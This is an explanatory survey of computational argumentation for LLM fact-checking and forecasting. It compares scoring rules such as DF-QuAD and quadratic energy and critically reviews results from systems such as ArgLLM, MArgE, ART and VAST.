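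Under the guarantee, a change can also have no effect. If one supporter has a strength of 1, the combined support is already 1, and further supporters add nothing. A change can also affect the claim's strength without changing the verdict. In the Kepler example with a base score of 0.71, a user could raise the attacking argument's score to the maximum of 1, and the claim's strength would still be 0.60. To get a verdict of "false", the user would have to lower the supporter's score too.

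The formula treats mistaken corrections the same way as good ones, so a user who adds a false argument and rates it highly will move the verdict towards the wrong answer. The proof shows that users can control the verdict predictably, but whether that leads to better decisions depends on the users. The paper includes no test with people.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where people can try this. Users move sliders to change the scores and press buttons to add attackers or supporters. They can also upload documents for the model to draw arguments from, or type new information into a chat for the program to turn into arguments. The site allows two layers of arguments, with up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument. The maximum is therefore 72 arguments, and few people would check that many scores, even though Dejl and colleagues limit the depth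 to avoid overloading users.

### Many weak arguments

To choose among several answers, Freedman and colleagues suggest treating each one as a claim and scoring it separately. The answers can then have different numbers of arguments, and DF-QuAD handles large numbers of arguments badly because many weak ones can outweigh a strong one. Ten supporters with a strength of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. From a neutral start, an answer with these ten supporters has a strength of 0.95, while an answer with one supporter of strength 0.85 has 0.93.

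The formula for combining supporting arguments gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. It would be right for ten arguments if they were unrelated and each had a 20% chance of settling the question alone. Ten poor reasons to believe that rice keeps for a week rarely meet those conditions. If they are rewordings of one reason, their combined strength should stay near 0.2, so a program has to merge duplicates before applying the formula.

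The claim's score can also hide a large difference in quality between its supporters and attackers when both sides have high combined strength. For example, if a claim has ten supporters rated 0.9 and ten attackers rated 0.4, the combined strengths are almost exactly 1 and 0.994, so the claim ends up at 0.503.

The *quadratic energy* semantics, which Nico Potyka published in 2018, adds strengths instead of multiplying. Let *E* be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers', and let

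$$h=\frac{E^2}{1+E^2}.$$

The claim's strength is $v_0+(1-v_0)h$ if *E* is positive and $v_0-v_0h$ if it is negative. The table compares the two rules for a claim that starts out neutral.

| Supporters | Attackers | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.511 |
| 0.85 | none | 0.925 | 0.710 |
| ten of 0.2 | none | 0.946 | 0.900 |
| ten of 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.521 | 0.785 |
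| ten of 0.9 | ten of 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.981 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Quadratic energy solves the problem in the fifth row but worsens the problem with weak arguments. Ten supporters scored at 0.2 each now far outweigh a single supporter or attacker scored at 0.85. The rule guarantees that any change a user makes has some effect, provided that no base score is exactly 0 or 1.

The last row comes from Alfano and colleagues, who use it to show how much the results of existing semantics can differ. They also object that quadratic energy depends only on the difference between the two sums. A claim with a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1 falls to 0.2, and adding 1,000 attackers and 1,000 supporters of the same strength would leave it at 0.2. Their alternative also takes the total into account, so nearly balanced arguments move a claim less. In one version, seven attackers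 and five supporters lower the claim only to 0.9.

In the ArgLLM experiments, replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy changed accuracy very little, because the graphs were small and the verdicts were either true or false. The choice matters more when the score itself is used, as in ranking answers, or when there are more than two possible verdicts.

### Training the writer and the scorer

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", and trains the models that write and score the arguments. The claim always starts at 0.5. Qwen3-8B can write any number of arguments for and against it, but no replies to them. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and the verdict is "false" up to 1/3, "true" from 2/3, and "uncertain" in between.

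The scorer is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number for each argument. It first learns to imitate the ratings the model gives when asked. The program then uses DF-QuAD to calculate the claim's strength from the scorer's outputs, and compares it with a target of 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones. Because DF-QuAD is a simple formula, the program can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would affect the error and adjust the scorer accordingly, without anyone supplying correct scores for individual arguments.

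The writer learns through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A set of arguments receives the full reward of 100 if it leads to the correct verdict. Otherwise, the reward shrinks as the claim's strength gets further from the correct range.

The researchers trained on 1,000 labelled claims and tested on TFU, a balanced set of 750 true, false and uncertain claims, and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent. For AVeriTeC, this is the average of the accuracies for the three verdicts, so guessing would give 33% on both datasets.

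| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5 | 45.4 |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on labels | 65.9 | 44.6 |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Arguments all scored 0.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Arguments scored by asking the model | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Trained writer, scores by asking | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| Trained scorer | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| Trained writer and scorer | 66.8 | 45.8 |

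Training the scorer helped much more than training the writer, and training both was no better than training the scorer alone. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the scorer may have been a poor fit for the trained writer's arguments because it had learned from different ones. The trained scorer clearly beat the untrained one on both datasets. On TFU, its lead over the fine-tuned direct answer was within the margin of error, and on AVeriTeC it did worse than the best direct method.

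The scorer in the table was trained on arguments by GPT-5, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. A scorer trained the same way on Qwen's own arguments reached only 58.8% and 41.5%, hardly better than asking directly. With Gemma 4 in place of Qwen, the best trained scorer on each dataset reached 51.7% and 40.4%, which beat the best untrained version (49.2% and 37.0%) but not direct answers (52.4% and 44.4%). The method can evidently help, but how much depends heavily on the setup.

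The number of arguments is informative by itself. In the row where every argument has a score of 0.5, only that number can affect the verdict, yet accuracy on TFU is just three points lower than with the model's ratings. The model is prompted to write as many arguments as it judges correct, so it may write fewer arguments against a claim it judges true.

DF-QuAD is also very sensitive to these counts. Three attackers with scores of 0.31 each have a combined strength of 0.67, which rules out a verdict of "true" however many good supporters there are. Two attackers with scores of 0.5 each also rule it out. Under quadratic energy, enough support could still outweigh the attackers in both cases.

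A scorer that produces more accurate verdicts doesn't necessarily score the arguments better. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in order of quality and kept the sets whose order Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the intended order, compared with 0.71 for the trained scorer in the table. Extra training on such rankings, and on giving reworded arguments similar scores, raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on TFU from 67.7% to 58.4%. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose slightly, and with quadratic energy, accuracy on TFU barely fell, so accurate verdicts and good argument scores may not conflict in general.

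The ranking may be weaker because the scorer reads the claim along with each argument. It could learn to recognise which claims are probably true and give their supporting arguments high scores regardless of their content. The uncertain claims in TFU may be especially easy to recognise because, as in training, they came from different datasets than the true and false ones. If the scorer does this, its scores mostly reflect its estimate of whether the claim is true, and they will mislead users who rely on them to learn which arguments are good. Giving the scorer irrelevant arguments would test this, since its verdicts should become much less accurate if they depend on the arguments' content.

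## Merging arguments from several models

An ArgLLM considers only the arguments that its one model generates, and that model may lack the decisive fact. A program can instead collect arguments from several models in one graph. The models contribute reasons instead of votes, so a good reason from one model can prevail even if the others disagree. The program also needs a rule for cases where two models give the same reason.

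### One tree from three models

Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, build and score such a graph in four steps.

1. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments about a claim. Each model chooses how many to write and which side each one takes. In a deeper version, it also writes up to three replies to each of its arguments, so the whole tree can hold 36 arguments.
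2. A program joins the trees at the claim. It either keeps every argument or merges those that mean nearly the same. To find these, a small language model turns each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program merges arguments whose lists are similar enough.
3. GPT-4o mini, which wrote none of the arguments, reads each one next to the statement it answers and picks one of seven labels, from "certain" (0.95) down to "uncertain" (0.05). The claim itself starts at 0.5, or GPT-4o mini rates it too, from "true" (0.95) to "false" (0.05).
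4. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and the verdict is "true" if this is at least 0.5.

In the first step, Llama and Phi are prompted to judge whether the claim is true and then write mostly arguments for that side. Because DF-QuAD is so sensitive to the number of arguments on each side, these first judgements can decide the verdict.

Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on claims from the same three datasets as the original ArgLLM experiments. The table shows accuracy in percent. GPT-4o mini also scored the arguments in the ArgLLM rows.

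| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model on each dataset | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Vote of three ArgLLMs, neutral start | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| MArgE, neutral start | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Vote of three ArgLLMs, claim rated | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
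| MArgE, claim rated | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| MArgE, claim rated, with replies | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

When the claim starts with a neutral score, MArgE clearly beats the majority vote only on StrategyClaim, even though GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model than those that wrote the arguments, scores them. Having GPT-4o mini rate the claim too adds 13 points on average, but the natural comparison is then with GPT-4o mini alone, which averages 78.5% across the three datasets, compared with 79.1% for the best version of MArgE. The small models' arguments seem to help with common misconceptions and hurt on medical claims, perhaps because these models know little medicine. The paper doesn't test GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim without any arguments, which would show more directly what the arguments add.

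The rule for combining strengths made little difference in the small ArgLLM graphs, but it matters here. On TruthfulClaim, replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 76.4% when GPT-4o mini gave the claim its initial rating. When the claim started from a neutral rating, the change in accuracy was at most 1.4 points. This is probably because DF-QuAD often keeps the claim close to GPT-4o mini's initial rating. Suppose GPT-4o mini rates a claim 0.95, and the tree has three attackers at 0.80 and two supporters at 0.65. DF-QuAD gives the attackers a combined strength of 0.99 and the supporters 0.88. These nearly cancel, so the claim falls only to 0.84. Quadratic energy compares the sums of the strengths, 2.4 and 1.3, and the claim falls to 0.43.

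### Comparison with free debate

Ng and colleagues also had pairs of the small models debate each claim for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other opposing it, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the debates between Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 82% or 84% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer, depending on which model went first. When Phi defended it, the judge was right only 59% or 68% of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer can't assign the correct side to the better debater, so the average over both assignments is the fairest measure.

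Averaged over all model pairs, roles and datasets, free debate was right 67.9% of the time and MArgE with replies 77.4%. GPT-4o mini alone was right 78.5% of the time. Debate therefore made the judge much less accurate, and MArgE avoided most of that loss. Even without replies, MArgE sent GPT-4o mini about eight times as much input as debate did, because each argument had its own prompt. Scoring several arguments at once would reduce this.

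### Ranking answers and counting reasons twice

To rank several answers, a program can treat each one as a claim, build a merged tree for it, calculate its strength and sort the answers by strength. The strengths are comparable only if an argument that applies to several answers appears in the tree for each of them. For example, "Bacterial spores survive cooking" counts against keeping rice for four days and against keeping it for a week. If the models mention it in only one of those trees, the other answer's strength will be too high.

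Counting a repeated reason twice can also change the ranking. Suppose two answers start at 0.5. Answer X has an attacker of 0.7 and a supporter of 0.6, which two models wrote independently in slightly different words. Answer Y has a supporter of 0.5 and an attacker of 0.45, so its strength is 0.525. If the program keeps both copies of X's supporter, they combine to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so X has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.70) = 0.57 and ranks first. If it merges them, X has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.45, and Y ranks first.

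A second copy of a supporter adds more evidence when the models arrived at it independently. Suppose two models both give the supporter "A food agency's guide allows four days." If each looked up the guide separately, the second copy confirms that the first model didn't make the claim up. The repetition adds little or nothing if both models learned the claim from the same web page or tend to make the same mistakes.

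Even when several models confirm a reason independently, it is more likely to be true but still counts as one reason. Suppose the argument based on the guide deserves a strength of 0.8 if the guide really says what the models claim. Before any model cites the guide, the claim about it has a 50% chance of being true, and a model is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One citation raises the probability to 75%, which gives the argument a score of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A second, independent citation raises the probability to 90% and the score to 0.72.

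| Treatment of the repeated reason | Support for X | X | Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count both copies | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.525 | X |
| Merge them | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 | Y |
| Merge them and credit the confirmation | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.525 | Y |

Counting both copies gives X more support than the guide would deserve if everyone were certain of what it said.

In MArgE's tests, though, merging similar arguments lowered accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. The average loss was only 0.8 points, so it may be due to chance. It could also come from the hidden vote, because merging two models' arguments removes the information that both took the same side. Or the program may have merged arguments that were similar in wording but different in content. For example, a small language model may rate "The refrigerator was at 3 °C" and "The refrigerator was at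 13 °C" as very similar.

### Merging forecasts

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, merge graphs about claims that something will happen by a certain date. They use three kinds of agent:

- An ArgLLM writes arguments from its own knowledge.
- A second kind of ArgLLM also reads the summaries of five relevant articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*, all published before the forecasting question closed.
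- The third kind doesn't write any arguments. It uses the article summaries themselves as arguments and labels each one as support, attack or neither.

Merging starts with the arguments that respond directly to the claim. The program compares arguments only if they all support or all attack the same statement. It merges those whose similarity is above a threshold, gives the merged argument the average or maximum of their base scores, and pools their replies. It then merges the replies in the same way. Because the program merges any pair above the threshold, a chain of similar arguments can become one argument even if the first and last have little in common.

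In an example from the paper, one agent gives a claim an attacking argument scored 0.2 and a supporting argument scored 0.8. A second agent gives it a similar attacker scored 0.7 and a different supporter scored 0.4. The second agent's attacker also has two similar supporters of its own, scored 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging merges the two attackers into one with a base score of 0.45, and merges that attacker's supporters into one with a score of 0.2, which raises the attacker's strength to 0.56. The claim's own two supporters have a combined strength of 0.88. Starting from a neutral score, the claim ends at 0.66, compared with 0.52 without merging.

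Neither averaging nor taking the maximum raises an argument's score when a second model agrees, so two copies rated 0.6 become one argument rated 0.6. Averaging can even make extra support harmful. If a second model rates the argument supporting X at only 0.2, the average is 0.4, and X's score falls from 0.45 to 0.35. Taking the maximum avoids this, but it always uses the most generous rating.

The tests used six language models and claims from two forecasting sites, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. News helped most on Metaculus, where it raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 68% to 81% in one setting. On Good Judgment Open, the agent that used summaries as arguments was right only 43% to 49% of the time from a neutral start. The researchers attribute this to the summaries not being written as arguments, and they left this agent out of the combinations.

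Gorur and colleagues report that merged pairs often beat at least one of their members, but a user who knew which member was more accurate could use that one alone. The results for ordinary ArgLLMs without replies cover 30 combinations of model pair and dataset. When claims started at 0.5, averaging beat the better member in none of the 30, and the maximum did in four. When claims started from the models' own confidence, averaging beat the better member in eight. For example, Mixtral and Mistral scored 70% and 71% alone on Good Judgment Open and 74% together. The paper concludes that averaging generally works better than the maximum, but when claims started at 0.5, the maximum was more accurate in 18 of the 30 combinations and averaging in only six.

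The paper reports more robust gains with three agents (an ordinary ArgLLM and one agent for each newspaper), but the results without replies look wrong. Averaging and taking the maximum gave identical accuracies in every combination, although they had differed by more than 15 points for some pairs of agents. Changing the model behind the *New York Times* agent also rarely changed the result. Most of the figures match those for the other two agents merged by taking the maximum, so the program may have left out the *New York Times* agent by mistake.

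With replies, some combinations of three agents did far worse than their members. Three Mixtral agents were each right about half the time on Good Judgment Open, but their combination was right only 28% of the time. Perhaps the merged graph labeled nearly every claim true when only about a quarter were. If so, always answering "false" would have been right about 75% of the time, as often as many of the agents. The paper doesn't report this baseline.

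### Arguments that compete in pairs

The methods described so far rate each argument separately. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also compares them in pairs. One model writes equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, and a judge compares every supporter with every attacker and picks the more persuasive one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these results into scores that add up to 1. Each argument's final score is the average of this score and a separate rating by the judge. A formula equivalent to DF-QuAD then gives the claim's strength.

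In the main experiment, each claim has one argument on each side, so there is only one contest. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are then 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Averaging these with the judge's ratings leaves the winner with at least 0.5 and the loser with at most 0.5. The judge's choice of winner therefore decides the verdict when the claim starts from a neutral score, whatever ratings the judge gives.

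The contests also reduce the effect of repeated arguments in some cases. If X's supporter beats the attacker, repeating the supporter barely changes X's strength, from 0.725 to 0.724, because the two copies share the winner's score. If the supporter loses, repeating it still raises X's strength from 0.225 to 0.33.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models that wrote the arguments. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the five writers.

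| Method | MedClaim | StrategyClaim | TruthfulClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer answers alone, step by step | 60.1 | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| ArgLLM, judge rates the arguments | 61.2 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| ART | 63.4 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Judge answers alone, step by step | 74.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 |

The contests improved on separate ratings by two to six points. But the judge was more accurate without any arguments than in any version of ART. As with MArgE, a user who can use the judge gets better verdicts by asking it about the claim directly, unless the arguments contain information that the judge lacks.

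Wadhwa and colleagues recommend a separate judge because a model may favour its own arguments. When the four smaller models judged their own arguments, accuracy was seven to nine points lower than when the 70B model judged them. But the 70B model is also far more capable, and on average ART did best when that model both wrote and judged the arguments. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separating the roles helps.

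Adding a layer of replies reduced ART's average accuracy from 69% to 56%, while ArgLLMs with the same depth reached 66%. A clever reply could greatly weaken a sound argument. If two replies are both rated 0.6, the contest between them changes their scores to 0.8 and 0.3, and a win for the attacking reply halves the strength of the argument it answers.

### Votes on the arguments

Merging can also start from people's arguments. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024), an earlier system, uses a language model to turn the peer reviews of a scientific paper into argument graphs, then combines the graphs to predict whether the paper will be accepted. One version predicted decisions better than a language model that read the reviews directly. If two reviewers find the same flaw without consulting each other, the second review confirms the first. But PeerArg predicts the editors' decision,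 so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the decision was right.

Another option is to have a panel vote on each argument and use the graph to keep the result consistent. In an example from Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2026), in *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, jurors consider four arguments about a crime with one culprit:

- Fingerprints: Suspect X left fingerprints on the safe.
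- Alibi: X has a convincing alibi.
- Witness: A witness saw suspect Y leave the scene alone.
- Visibility: The witness couldn't see well.

The attacks between these arguments allow three positions: Fingerprints and Visibility (X is guilty), Alibi and Witness (Y is guilty), or Alibi and Visibility (neither is). Suppose four of five jurors accept Fingerprints and reject Alibi, and three of five accept Witness and reject Visibility. A majority vote on each argument accepts Fingerprints and Witness, which convicts both suspects. A better rule is to score only the three consistent positions, adding a point each time a juror agrees with the position about an argument and subtracting a point each time a juror disagrees. The scores are 4, −4 and −8, so the first position wins and X is found guilty.

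Rossie and colleagues' VAST test measures how often such rules recover a known truth. It uses 726 random graphs with 5 to 40 arguments, in which every link is an attack. Each graph has at least two acceptable positions, and a program picks one at random as the truth. The program then generates 100 voters who, on average, judge a fixed share of the arguments correctly. A rule gets full credit for returning only the true position and partial credit for returning it along with others.

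When voters judged 60% of arguments correctly, the points rule found the truth over 95% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often a majority vote on each argument did so, 25% and about 70%. The higher figure is more plausible, because a majority of 100 independent voters of this quality would be right about 98% of the time on a single argument, and roughly two thirds of the time on all 20 arguments in a graph. With five voters, the points rule still found the truth in 50% to 60% of cases, while the majority vote almost never did.

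Several other rules failed in informative ways:

- A rule that first turns votes into labels (accepted, rejected or undecided) and then merges the labels worked well only when every vote was correct. It couldn't resolve disagreements.
- A rule that counts what share of a voter's accepted arguments a position contains can't tell a position from a larger one that includes it. If the truth is A alone and a voter accepts only A, the positions "A" and "A and B" both get a perfect score. When smaller positions also counted as acceptable, this rule got only about 70% even with perfect votes.
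- A rule that deletes attacks by unpopular arguments on more popular ones did very well in the main test. It also fell to about 70% when smaller positions counted, because deleting attacks changes which positions are acceptable.
- Rules that protect the least satisfied voter did relatively well with unreliable voters, but many of the rules lost about 40 points when graphs had many acceptable positions, often because they returned several of them.

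VAST makes the task easier for rules that use the graph. The truth is always one of the graph's acceptable positions, and returning all of those positions scores about 30% without using any votes. The voters' errors are also independent, and every attack in the graph is correct. A graph that a language model extracts from text will have missing and false attacks, so the true position may not be acceptable. Rossie and colleagues also leave out gradual semantics, so their results don't show whether DF-QuAD would recover the truth from the same graphs and votes.
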